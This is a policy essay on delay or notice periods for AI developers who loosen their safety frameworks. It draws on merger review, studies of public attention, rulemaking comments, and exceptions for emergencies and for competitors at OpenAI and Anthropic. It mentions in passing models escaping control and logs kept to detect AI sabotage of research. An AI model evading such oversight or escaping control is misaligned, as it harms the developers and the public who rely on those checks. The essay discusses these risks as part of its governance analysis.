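Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the companies' notification expires if they don't complete the deal within a year after the wait ends. If notices of AI policy changes expired in a similar way, a developer couldn't give notice early and keep the permission in reserve for years.

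Companies that ignore the wait can owe up to $53,088 a day at 2025 rates. In one recent case, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that the company being bought had let the buyers run much of its business before the wait ended. An AI developer might give selected customers a new model during the notice period and call it a test, so a rule for AI would have to define what counts as acting early.

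### Few deals end up in court

The FTC and DOJ look closely at only a small share of the deals that companies report. The figures below come from the two agencies, whose fiscal year ends in September. The percentages exclude filings on which the agencies couldn't have issued a second request.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Waits ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
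| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 |

In fiscal year 2025 the agencies took action against 18 deals, including two that companies hadn't reported under the Act. The agencies sued over five and settled another five without a contested lawsuit. Companies abandoned four and restructured four after the agencies raised concerns. Most of the changes therefore came from bargaining, but the companies knew the agencies could sue if they refused.

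Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can change a deal. The FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, because GTCR already owned Surmodics' main competitor in coatings for medical devices. The court ruled against the FTC, but the lawsuit had prompted GTCR to sell part of the competing business. If the FTC had been entitled only to notice of the deal, GTCR would have had much less reason to sell.

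In fiscal year 2016, the agencies granted about 80% of requests to end the wait early, but from 2022 to 2024 they granted only eight out of nearly 3,000 (see the last column of the table). An AI law could let an authority shorten the wait for a change that loosens a policy to correct a mistake, but developers couldn't count on the authority to do it.

Merger control is also a better test of scrutiny by officials than of scrutiny by the public, because the law keeps the filings confidential. The public often hears about big deals in other ways, and competitors or customers can tell the agencies what they know, but the agencies can act without a public campaign.

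### What happened when small deals became exempt

Most mergers are too small to have to be reported. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) explains that the law sets a minimum size because the antitrust agencies have limited resources. In 2001 that minimum rose from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. Antitrust law still applied to the newly exempt deals, and the agencies could still sue to stop them, but the companies no longer had to give notice or wait.

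In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this rule change to study what notice had been achieving. As in the research on gun waiting periods, he used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected group.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of that rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. Before 2001, some competitors apparently didn't try to merge because they expected the agencies to notice. Counts of blocked deals don't include mergers that were never attempted, so the small number of lawsuits understates the wait's effect.

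Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study doesn't show whether the additional mergers harmed competition. The criticism is fair, because two small companies may merge to compete better with a large one. Wollmann's later research on American dialysis clinics partly answers it. He found that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, left local markets with less competition and made care worse. He estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits and cost only $10 million. Dialysis may be unusual, though, because patients need treatment several times a week and can't easily travel far for it.

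The 2001 change removed the notice and the wait but left the agencies' power to sue. The increase in mergers suggests that this power deters much less when officials don't hear about a deal in advance. This supports adding a notice period to AI policies where an authority can already act, but it doesn't show what a notice period would do in a developer's voluntary policy, where no authority could block the change.

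Companies also exploit the limits of the reporting rule. Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, which was testing a new kind of heart valve, for $115 million plus later payments, when the reporting threshold was $119.5 million. A day later, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, the only other American company with such a valve in clinical trials. The government alleged that Edwards had also promised a $25 million investment as part of the first deal, which would have put that deal over the threshold.

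A court stopped the JenaValve purchase. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that in November 2026, Edwards and the seller of JC Medical agreed to pay $12 million, the largest penalty ever for failing to report a deal, while denying that they had broken the law. It also reports that companies, particularly in AI, are using licensing agreements and mass hiring of a rival's staff to get the benefits of a merger without a review. A developer could similarly avoid review of its safety policy by splitting one large loosening into several that each looked too small to report.

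### Who could block a looser AI policy?

State attorneys general already enforce the American AI laws, and in recent merger cases they have acted when federal officials didn't. After the DOJ declined to challenge the merger of two broadcasters, Nexstar and TEGNA, a group of states and the television company DIRECTV won an order keeping the businesses separate, according to Mondaq's *US M&A Activity*. The companies had already closed the deal, and the court worried that combining the businesses would make the merger harder to undo later.

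The AI laws give attorneys general much weaker tools, mainly fines, and loosening a framework isn't illegal in itself. A state could change this by requiring developers to send any looser framework to the state's attorney general before using it, and by letting the attorney general seek a court order during the wait. But if several states did this, a developer might have to satisfy each of them before correcting a mistake.

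The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power to restrict models since August 2026, but companies that sign the EU's code of practice can send it an updated framework a few days after adopting it. The Commission could still act against a model released under the updated framework, but it has no guaranteed time to examine the framework first. If anyone can download the model's weights, a restriction after release may come too late.

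The US government has restricted models without such a procedure. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an outline for new legislation from the policy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily and effectively limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for pausing models in the most serious cases. Merger law has such a procedure, with published deadlines and a judge who can reject the government's case.

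OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power such a procedure should give the government. In a proposal published on June 2, 2026, OpenAI recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable ones before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

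OpenAI's version avoids giving one government office the power to decide which models the public can use. That is a serious advantage, because officials could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Developers would still have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded, and they could be liable for severe harm. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique of OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) points out that liability doesn't undo a catastrophe, and she considers this the weakest part of the design.

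Neither proposal, as Khan describes them, is about changes to a company's safety policy. If the government could block any model that failed its own safety standards, a developer loosening its policy on public releases would matter less. But tests before public release wouldn't necessarily cover how a company uses a model internally or protects it from theft. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 change concerned theft by employees, and testing Claude Opus 4's capabilities wouldn't have shown whether the company's protection against this was good enough.

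An authority would also need a legal test for which changes to block. Merger officials, for example, can challenge a deal that may "substantially lessen competition". ARI argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. Without such a standard, an authority that received a looser policy could check that the developer had filed the right documents but would have no grounds to object to their contents. The EU's code comes closest to setting one by requiring frameworks to be at least state-of-the-art, though exactly what that rules out is unclear.

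### Is 30 days long enough to judge a safety policy?

Government officials may not have the staff or knowledge to judge a safety policy in 30 days, but the number of cases shouldn't be a problem. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so even if each loosened its policy four times a year, an authority would have 20 cases a year, compared with about 2,000 for the merger agencies.

Lack of knowledge is a bigger problem. Merger officials can draw on decades of court decisions and economic research, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control or automating AI research. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the hardest thing to pay for will be experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Many of these experts would have to come from those companies and might hope to go back.

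The second request is a good answer to part of this objection, because in the first 30 days officials only have to decide whether a change deserves a closer look and what to ask about it. Suppose a developer files a looser policy on March 1 and the authority asks for its internal test results on March 20. If the developer supplies them on April 19, the authority has until May 19 to go to court. If the developer took two months longer to answer, it would have to wait two months longer to use the new policy.

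OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent. Khan observes that the evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because a missed deadline would automatically free the developer to release its model. She suggests a limited extension instead. Merger law also lets companies go ahead when an agency does nothing, but an overworked agency can prevent this by sending a second request, which takes far less work than finishing the review. If the agency misses a harmful deal, it can still sue later.

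Officials also need enough information at the start to know what to ask. The merger agencies introduced a longer filing form in February 2025 because they considered the existing one, nearly 50 years old, inadequate for modern deals. A federal judge struck down the new form a year later. As of November 2026, companies can use the old form again, and the government's appeal is on hold until December 31, by which time the agencies hope to propose a replacement.

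An AI authority could prepare before a developer filed anything. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies tell governments when they expect to finish training a model and how capable they expect it to be, so that evaluators can have staff ready. An authority with this information would also know whether a developer proposing a looser policy had a model likely to need it.

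If the authority gets more time, the developer has to wait longer, and no one can be sure how long. Paramount agreed to delay its merger with Warner Bros. Discovery until as late as June 2027 while a judge considers a lawsuit by several states. It has promised Warner's shareholders $650 million for every quarter the deal doesn't close, starting in October 2026. If an AI developer expected to gain from a looser rule for only 40 days, a second request could make the change worthless even if the authority never went to court.

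Merger law limits this power in a few ways. Companies can complain about an excessive request to a senior official who isn't responsible for the case, and in July 2026 the DOJ returned to asking first for the documents most likely to settle its concerns. But neither measure would do much to prevent political pressure. The Supreme Court has ruled that presidents can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, and the head of the DOJ's antitrust division left in February 2026 amid reports of clashes with the White House over merger enforcement. An AI authority under similar pressure could delay a policy change by a company the president disliked, or let one he favoured loosen its policy without asking any questions.

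## Does public scrutiny last as long as a notice period?

Most people would probably forget about a looser AI safety policy long before a 90-day notice period ended. A few specialists would keep studying it, and they can take more than a month to publish their most careful criticism. In the few cases so far, criticism has had the most effect when the company hadn't finalized its decision and needed someone else's support to carry it out.

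### How quickly attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention follows an "issue-attention cycle". A problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent for a short time and then fades from public attention, usually still unsolved. People are alarmed and keen to fix the problem at first, but lose interest as they realise what a solution would require. Downs wanted to know whether attention lasts long enough to create political pressure, and the same question applies to a notice period.

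Downs's cycle has no timetable, and critics have objected that he neglected the ways people can keep attention on an issue. But he expected the organisations and programmes that people set up at the height of public concern to outlast it.

Attention may now come and go faster than it did in 1972. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) found, in several decades of data, that interest in cultural items now rises more steeply and that each burst is shorter. Social media can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in books, web searches and the popularity of films, according to University College Cork's *Abundance of information narrows our collective attention span* (2019).

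*The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examines citations of academic articles and patents, and online attention to songs, films and biographies. Attention fell quickly while it depended on people talking to each other, then more slowly once it depended on written and recorded material. Even the quick stage lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20–30 years for biographies, so we can't infer from these figures how long people would remember a company's announcement.

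The two-stage pattern is still a useful way to think about a notice period. Suppose that on the first day, general readers account for 90% of the attention to a looser policy, and their interest halves every three days. Specialists account for the other 10%, and their interest halves every 90 days. The percentage of the original attention left after t days is:

90 × 2^(−t/3) + 10 × 2^(−t/90)

| Day | General readers | Specialists | Total |
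|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 7 | 18% | 9% | 27% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 8% | 8% |
| 60 | Almost 0% | 6% | 6% |
| 90 | Almost 0% | 5% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI safety policies. If they are roughly right, general readers have moved on by day 30, so shortening a notice period from 90 days to 30 still wouldn't hold the public's attention until the period ended. It would only give specialists two months less to scrutinize the change.

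### Announcing changes on busy news days

Politicians seem to take advantage of short attention spans. *Media attention and strategic timing in politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2022) found that, over four decades, US presidents were more likely to sign executive orders just before days when other important stories dominated the news and could crowd them out.

The details make a coincidence less likely. A president has little reason to hide an order that nobody would report or object to, and Djourelova and Durante found the pattern only when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress and were therefore more likely to criticise him. It also came mainly from orders that were likely to make the news and attract bad publicity.

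An AI developer could use the same tactic, and it can create its own distraction by publishing a looser policy on the day it launches a popular product. A fixed notice period would make this less effective. The company could still choose a busy day for the announcement, but it couldn't predict the news for the next 90 days. Journalists would also know when the change was due to take effect and could return to the story then.

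On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date because of Hegseth's deadline, and the dispute may have drawn more readers to the policy change. But under a 90-day notice period, people would have had until May 25 to examine the new policy, long after that deadline.

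### Whose comments change a regulation?

American regulators generally have to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones before adopting a final version, which gives critics something like a notice period.

The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 regulations from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that agencies tended to change their final rules as businesses wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. Marissa Martino Golden's earlier study of 11 regulations found no undue business influence, so the size of this bias is uncertain. Businesses may get more changes because they can pay experts to write detailed comments, which are harder for officials to dismiss.

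If AI developers invited public comments on looser policies, some of the most polished comments would probably come from large customers. Some of those customers would want the looser policy because it would give them a better model sooner. Independent researchers could write equally detailed objections if they had the time and money.

Studies of regulations probably overstate what a comment period would achieve at an AI company, because a regulator that ignores a serious objection can lose in court, while a developer with a voluntary policy could disregard every comment.

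### OpenAI's restructuring

The clearest case of critics changing an AI company's plans concerned OpenAI's ownership. On December 27, 2024, the company announced a plan to reduce the role of the nonprofit that controlled it. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The corporation would run its own operations, while the nonprofit would own shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health and education.

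OpenAI made the announcement on a Friday between Christmas and New Year, when few people follow the news, but opposition kept growing. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already suing to stop the company from becoming a conventional business, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was reviewing the plan.

In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. The group argued that nonprofit control legally required OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, and that the plan would take this protection away from the public.

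The letter appeared almost four months after the announcement. If OpenAI had needed only to give 90 days' notice, it could have completed the restructuring on March 27, weeks before the letter came out.

On May 5, OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Negotiations over the details continued until October 28, when both attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. The Foundation's safety committee kept its authority to stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general kept some rights to oversee the company.

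The critics won their main demand, at least on paper, but lost others. OpenAI had capped how much its investors could earn, with any profit above the caps going to the nonprofit. *Not For Private Gain* opposed removing the caps, but OpenAI removed them. The Foundation and the company began with almost the same board members, so the Foundation's control may mean less in practice.

The attorneys general probably made the biggest difference. State law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets, so they could have taken OpenAI to court. OpenAI also had a reason to settle, because part of a large investment from SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. The critics gave officials legal arguments and showed that people cared about the result, and the former employees could describe from experience what nonprofit control had meant inside the company. But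 an open letter alone seems very unlikely to have changed OpenAI's plan so much.

### What happened after Anthropic dropped its pledge?

Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day of its release in February 2026, and no authority had to approve it. The press covered the change immediately. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened with the dropped pledge, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reached readers who don't usually follow AI policy.

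The quick coverage got the main point right but some details wrong. PC Gamer, for example, called Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap by the name of Google DeepMind's framework.

Karnofsky (2026) had pushed for the change inside Anthropic, and he defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of the release. He predicted that some people would be upset and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. But he accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

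Zvi published a detailed reply five weeks later, on April 1. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He also thanked the company for openly admitting that it wouldn't keep them. He planned a second post that week on the text of the new policy.

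The revisions that Anthropic (2026) has logged can be set beside the criticism:

| Days after the release | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anthropic releases version 3.0, and Karnofsky defends it |
| 36 | Zvi publishes the first part of his criticism |
| 37 | Version 3.1 clarifies two passages that readers had asked about |
| 64 | Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports |
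| 91 | Version 3.3 revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 134 | Another revision takes effect, still without the old pledge |

With 30 days' notice, Zvi's first post would have come six days after the policy took effect. With 60 days' notice, it would have left 24 days to respond to it, and with 90 days' notice, 54 days. He might have published sooner if he had faced a deadline, since he had little reason to hurry once the policy was in force.

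Readers did get some changes to the wording. Version 3.0 described a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean progress in AI as a whole or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because researchers could become twice as productive while a shortage of computing power held back overall progress. The change therefore made the policy clearer without making it stricter.

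Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause development whenever it considered this appropriate. That was already true under version 3.0, and it is much weaker than a promise to pause. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review, but Anthropic didn't connect this change to the criticism in its log.

Anthropic still hadn't restored the pledge in the July version. It promised to delay dangerous models in some situations, but these depend on what its competitors are doing. In all other cases, it would only "strongly consider" a pause.

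The criticism of OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite had even less visible effect. Specialists were still examining the framework later that year, but more than 16 months after the rewrite, OpenAI was still using the same text, including the clauses it had loosened.

### Objecting before a decision is final

Anthropic responded more quickly to criticism of a bill it had drafted for Congress, which leaked in October 2026. AI safety advocates complained that the bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model. By October 20 the company had announced that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, objected that it would override important parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for federal officials to block a model. Dario Amodei answered him publicly and at length, according to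 Zvi.

A promise to revise a bill doesn't guarantee a better one, but Anthropic conceded more here than it had over its pledge to pause. One likely reason is that a draft is easier to change than a policy the company has already adopted and defended. This supports giving critics time before a change takes effect.

But Anthropic also needed other people to pass its bill, and OpenAI needed to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure. Neither company needed outside approval to loosen its safety policy. The cases therefore differ in subject and in who had power, as well as in when critics could object, and four cases are too few to separate these explanations. A notice period alone would give critics of a safety policy the time that OpenAI's opponents had, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to block the change.

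Attention can also return after it fades. Calvin's list of complaints in October included the February rewrite, eight months after Anthropic adopted it. The company's share sale in November gave critics another chance to be heard. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared a few days before the sale that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors.

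On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. This is a substantial delay when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out in remarks quoted in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei described the decision as proactive and denied that a safety incident had caused it. Public criticism may have contributed, but we can't tell from the timing alone.

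Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan presents this as an attempt to address some of the critics' concerns. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. This is a cooling-off period for using new models in research, so it wouldn't slow a change to the company's safety policy.

Specialists were examining these promises within days. In September, Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the commitment but complained that AI companies weren't providing the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei calls Anthropic's latest measures voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

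## Do exceptions for emergencies and competitors defeat the delay?

A delay rule needs an exception for emergencies, and a narrow one would leave most of the rule intact. Exceptions for competitors are more dangerous because at least one of several developers will often be less careful than the others, which could trigger the exception. OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do.

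### When waiting would do harm

Suppose a framework requires a developer to copy all records of its AI research into one central store, so that staff can search them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic plans to centralise logs similarly for its most important development work. Thieves then break into the developer's store, which also contains details of the company's security. Switching the store off would count as loosening the policy, because the framework requires it. Under a 90-day notice period, the developer would have to keep filling the store for three more months.

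Most emergencies don't create this problem, because a developer can obey a prohibition by doing nothing. If the framework bans releasing a model before an outside laboratory has tested it, and thieves break into the laboratory, the developer can cut off the laboratory's access and postpone the release without changing the rule.

The case is harder when a new model replaces a faulty one. Say criminals have found a way around the safeguards on a model that hospitals already use. The developer has a safer version ready, but its framework requires 30 days of outside testing first. Leaving the old model running helps the criminals, but switching it off harms the hospitals. Releasing the new version early may be the safest choice.

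An emergency exception could apply only when keeping the old rule would cause serious harm and the developer couldn't prevent that harm by pausing the activity. A company that merely faced a late launch would normally fail this test. It might still argue that defenders urgently needed its new model to find software flaws before criminals did, and that argument would sometimes be right. Someone has to judge such claims quickly, and who does so matters at least as much as the exception's wording.

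OpenAI has a fast track for its Safety Advisory Group to review a rapidly developing risk. It lets the company respond faster, but it doesn't define when the company may drop a safeguard without notice.

### Five sixths in Sweden and Finland

Sweden and Finland let politicians shorten the wait for a constitutional amendment if nearly all of them agree. In Sweden, the Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution can waive the nine-month period before the election if five sixths of its members agree. On a committee of 17, that takes 15 votes, so any three members can block the waiver. The waiver doesn't remove the election or the second vote.

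Finland's exception goes further. Normally, parliament approves a constitutional amendment by a simple majority, and the parliament formed after the next election must adopt it by a two-thirds majority. If five sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent, the same parliament can adopt it by a two-thirds majority without waiting for an election. With all 200 members voting, the declaration needs 167 votes, so 34 members can block it.

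Neither threshold requires proof of an emergency. Opponents decide whether the reason for hurrying is good enough, and they usually have an incentive to refuse if it isn't. But an attack or a disaster can frighten almost everyone into agreeing at once, and may produce a five-sixths majority within days, when a cooling-off period would be most useful.

A company could adopt the five-sixths threshold, but it would struggle to create an opposition that would vote against changes. On a board of seven, five sixths means six votes. At Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses three directors, any two of them could then block a fast change, which would be a real check if they were willing to use it. At OpenAI, where one person can make the final decision, a supermajority rule would have no effect until the company gave that decision to a larger group.

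### "Good cause" in American regulation

American agencies can decide for themselves that a new regulation can't wait. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip the usual public comments if it has "good cause" to find them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Good cause also lets it skip the normal 30-day wait between publishing a regulation and putting it into effect. The agency has to explain its reasons in the regulation, and people harmed by the regulation can challenge those reasons in court.

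The exception has obvious uses. If inspectors find that an airliner part is likely to fail, the aviation regulator shouldn't have to collect comments for two months before ordering repairs. The law on layoff notices has a similar exception for unforeseeable business problems.

But "contrary to the public interest" can cover much more than emergencies. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception, where the law allowed, to repeal regulations that they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. He argued that keeping an unlawful regulation is against the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary if the law requires its repeal. Some of these regulations had been in force for years, so the case for skipping comments rested on the agencies' confidence in their reading of the law.

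An AI developer could reason in the same way about nearly any loosening. If it believes a safeguard is useless, it can conclude that keeping it for 90 more days helps nobody and that comments are unnecessary. The people proposing a change usually believe this, but they may be wrong, and the notice period exists partly to check. An exception for AI policies should therefore depend on harm that will happen during the wait, not on the developer's confidence in the new rule.

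A court can strike down an American regulation if the agency didn't have a good enough reason to rush it. If a developer abused an exception in a voluntary policy, outsiders would normally have no similar way to restore the old rule.

### When OpenAI may follow a rival down

OpenAI's competitor exception lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

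These are real restrictions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The Safety Advisory Group can advise, and the board can reverse a decision, but no outsider has to confirm the evidence. The framework also sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement. OpenAI's shorter announcement of the framework lists the acknowledgement among the things the company would do "first", which suggests it would come before the adjustment.

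The requirement to stay more protective than the rival may be weak. If the rival blocks 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, OpenAI could drop to 11% and still meet it. Only the condition on overall risk could then prevent the drop, and that condition depends on what OpenAI considers "meaningful".

Several developers could each pass that test and together still increase the risk substantially. Say the rival's model creates a 1% chance of a disaster each year. Five other developers each conclude that matching it would add only 0.2 percentage points, which they don't consider meaningful. If all five go ahead, the risk doubles to 2%.

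OpenAI can also take rivals into account without formally using the competitor exception. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". A careless rival could therefore influence what counts as good enough without OpenAI acknowledging an adjustment.

Fortune reported that critics objected to the exception as soon as it appeared. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced using it since, and the company required stronger safeguards for Astra. The exception may change in the planned rewrite.

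OpenAI could use this exception without amending its framework, just as it could lift the halt on Critical models. A delay rule would therefore have to treat any use of the exception as a loosening.

### How Anthropic reversed its exception

Anthropic's exceptions became broader over time. Its 2023 policy foresaw substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would have consulted governments first and made its case publicly as far as possible.

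The 2024 version applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

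Anthropic doesn't appear to have used either exception, but it replaced the policy in February 2026. It feared that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". A company that can rewrite its policy immediately has little need for an exception, but a notice period that slowed rewriting would give it much more reason to use one. The lack of use so far is therefore weak evidence that companies would rarely use exceptions under a notice period.

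The current policy reverses the old arrangement. Anthropic used to promise safeguards unless a rival's conduct justified lowering them. It now promises to delay dangerous models only if it has evidence that its competitive position makes this reasonable:

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay if necessary? |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
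| It has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show their models are safe | Yes, until it matches their overall risk reduction |
| The race is close and one competitor is careless | No |
| It can't tell which situation applies | It uses its "best judgment" |

These promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but couldn't automate research wouldn't trigger them. Anthropic separately promises to maintain its existing protections against such weapons.

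Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead also weakens during the delay, because rivals can catch up. Suppose the company is five months ahead and considers any lead over two months significant. If its rivals keep working while it waits, its lead will fall to two months after three months of waiting, and the promise will end. If the safeguards need six months of work, Anthropic may go ahead when that work is only halfway through. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", so it could also decide that the promise had ended earlier.

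The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The appendix containing these promises doesn't require Anthropic to announce that it has lost its lead, or to publish the evidence. Outsiders might learn about the lost lead from a later risk report, but they could easily miss the day the promise stopped applying.

Anthropic's six-week training delay doesn't seem to have depended on this appendix. Amodei wrote that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic would seldom have a large enough lead for the promise to last long.

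### How often would a rival provide an excuse?

A developer needs only one careless rival to justify a competitor exception. If n rivals each have a probability p of being careful, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one is careless is:

1 − pⁿ

| Chance that each rival is careful | At least one of four is careless | At least one of ten is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 40% |
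| 80% | 59% | 89% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so each has four rivals, and including more foreign developers could bring the number closer to ten. Developers copy one another, so their choices aren't fully independent, and a common standard could make them all more careful. But the chance that at least one company gives its rivals an excuse to skip the delay rises quickly with the number of companies, even if most behave well.

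techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in a personal newsletter, makes this objection to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That goes too far as a prediction, since a law or a treaty could bind all the leading developers. Without one, it is a reasonable description of the incentives.

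Companies can also cite one another. If developer A lowers a safeguard because developer B has released a dangerous model without it, B can then cite A's weaker safeguard as a reason not to restore its own. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival limits how far this can go, but the requirement applies only to OpenAI.

### Does restraint hand the lead to someone worse?

Competitor exceptions are easiest to justify for misuse. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives full instructions for a biological weapon, blocking those instructions on OpenAI's model may stop very few attackers. A careful company that halts its work could also lose customers and researchers to a careless rival. It would then have less money for safety research and less influence on the industry.

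Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices more strongly than one that is behind, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Zvi reproduces, includes a blunter comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei writes in a footnote to his essay that a company can still improve its rivals' practices from behind, though less effectively.

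The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control. If a rival's model might escape its developer's control, that doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to run a model that might escape too, because each model adds its own danger. OpenAI's exception applies to every category of risk the company tracks, and it doesn't distinguish safeguards against misuse from safeguards against models that pursue their own aims. The condition on overall risk might stop OpenAI from applying the exception to the second kind of safeguard, but explicitly excluding that kind would be safer.

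A short period of restraint also doesn't necessarily make a company lose its position. In October 2026, according to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That loss is substantial, but it came from a four-month delay, and Anthropic still chose to delay its next training run later that year. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September despite the competitive disadvantage, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна.

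Both companies restrained themselves without waiting for every rival to do the same. But they also chose when to stop and when to resume, so these cases don't show that they could withstand a binding 90-day wait at a time they hadn't chosen. When a company's lead lasts only a few months, such a wait could use up most of it. How much that matters for safety depends on who catches up, because losing three months to another careful developer would hurt the company far more than the public.

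### Can safeguards on the exception save the delay?

The four most obvious remedies are a supermajority, outside confirmation, automatic expiry and publication on the day of use. They work differently in the case of the hacked log store than in the case of the careless rival.

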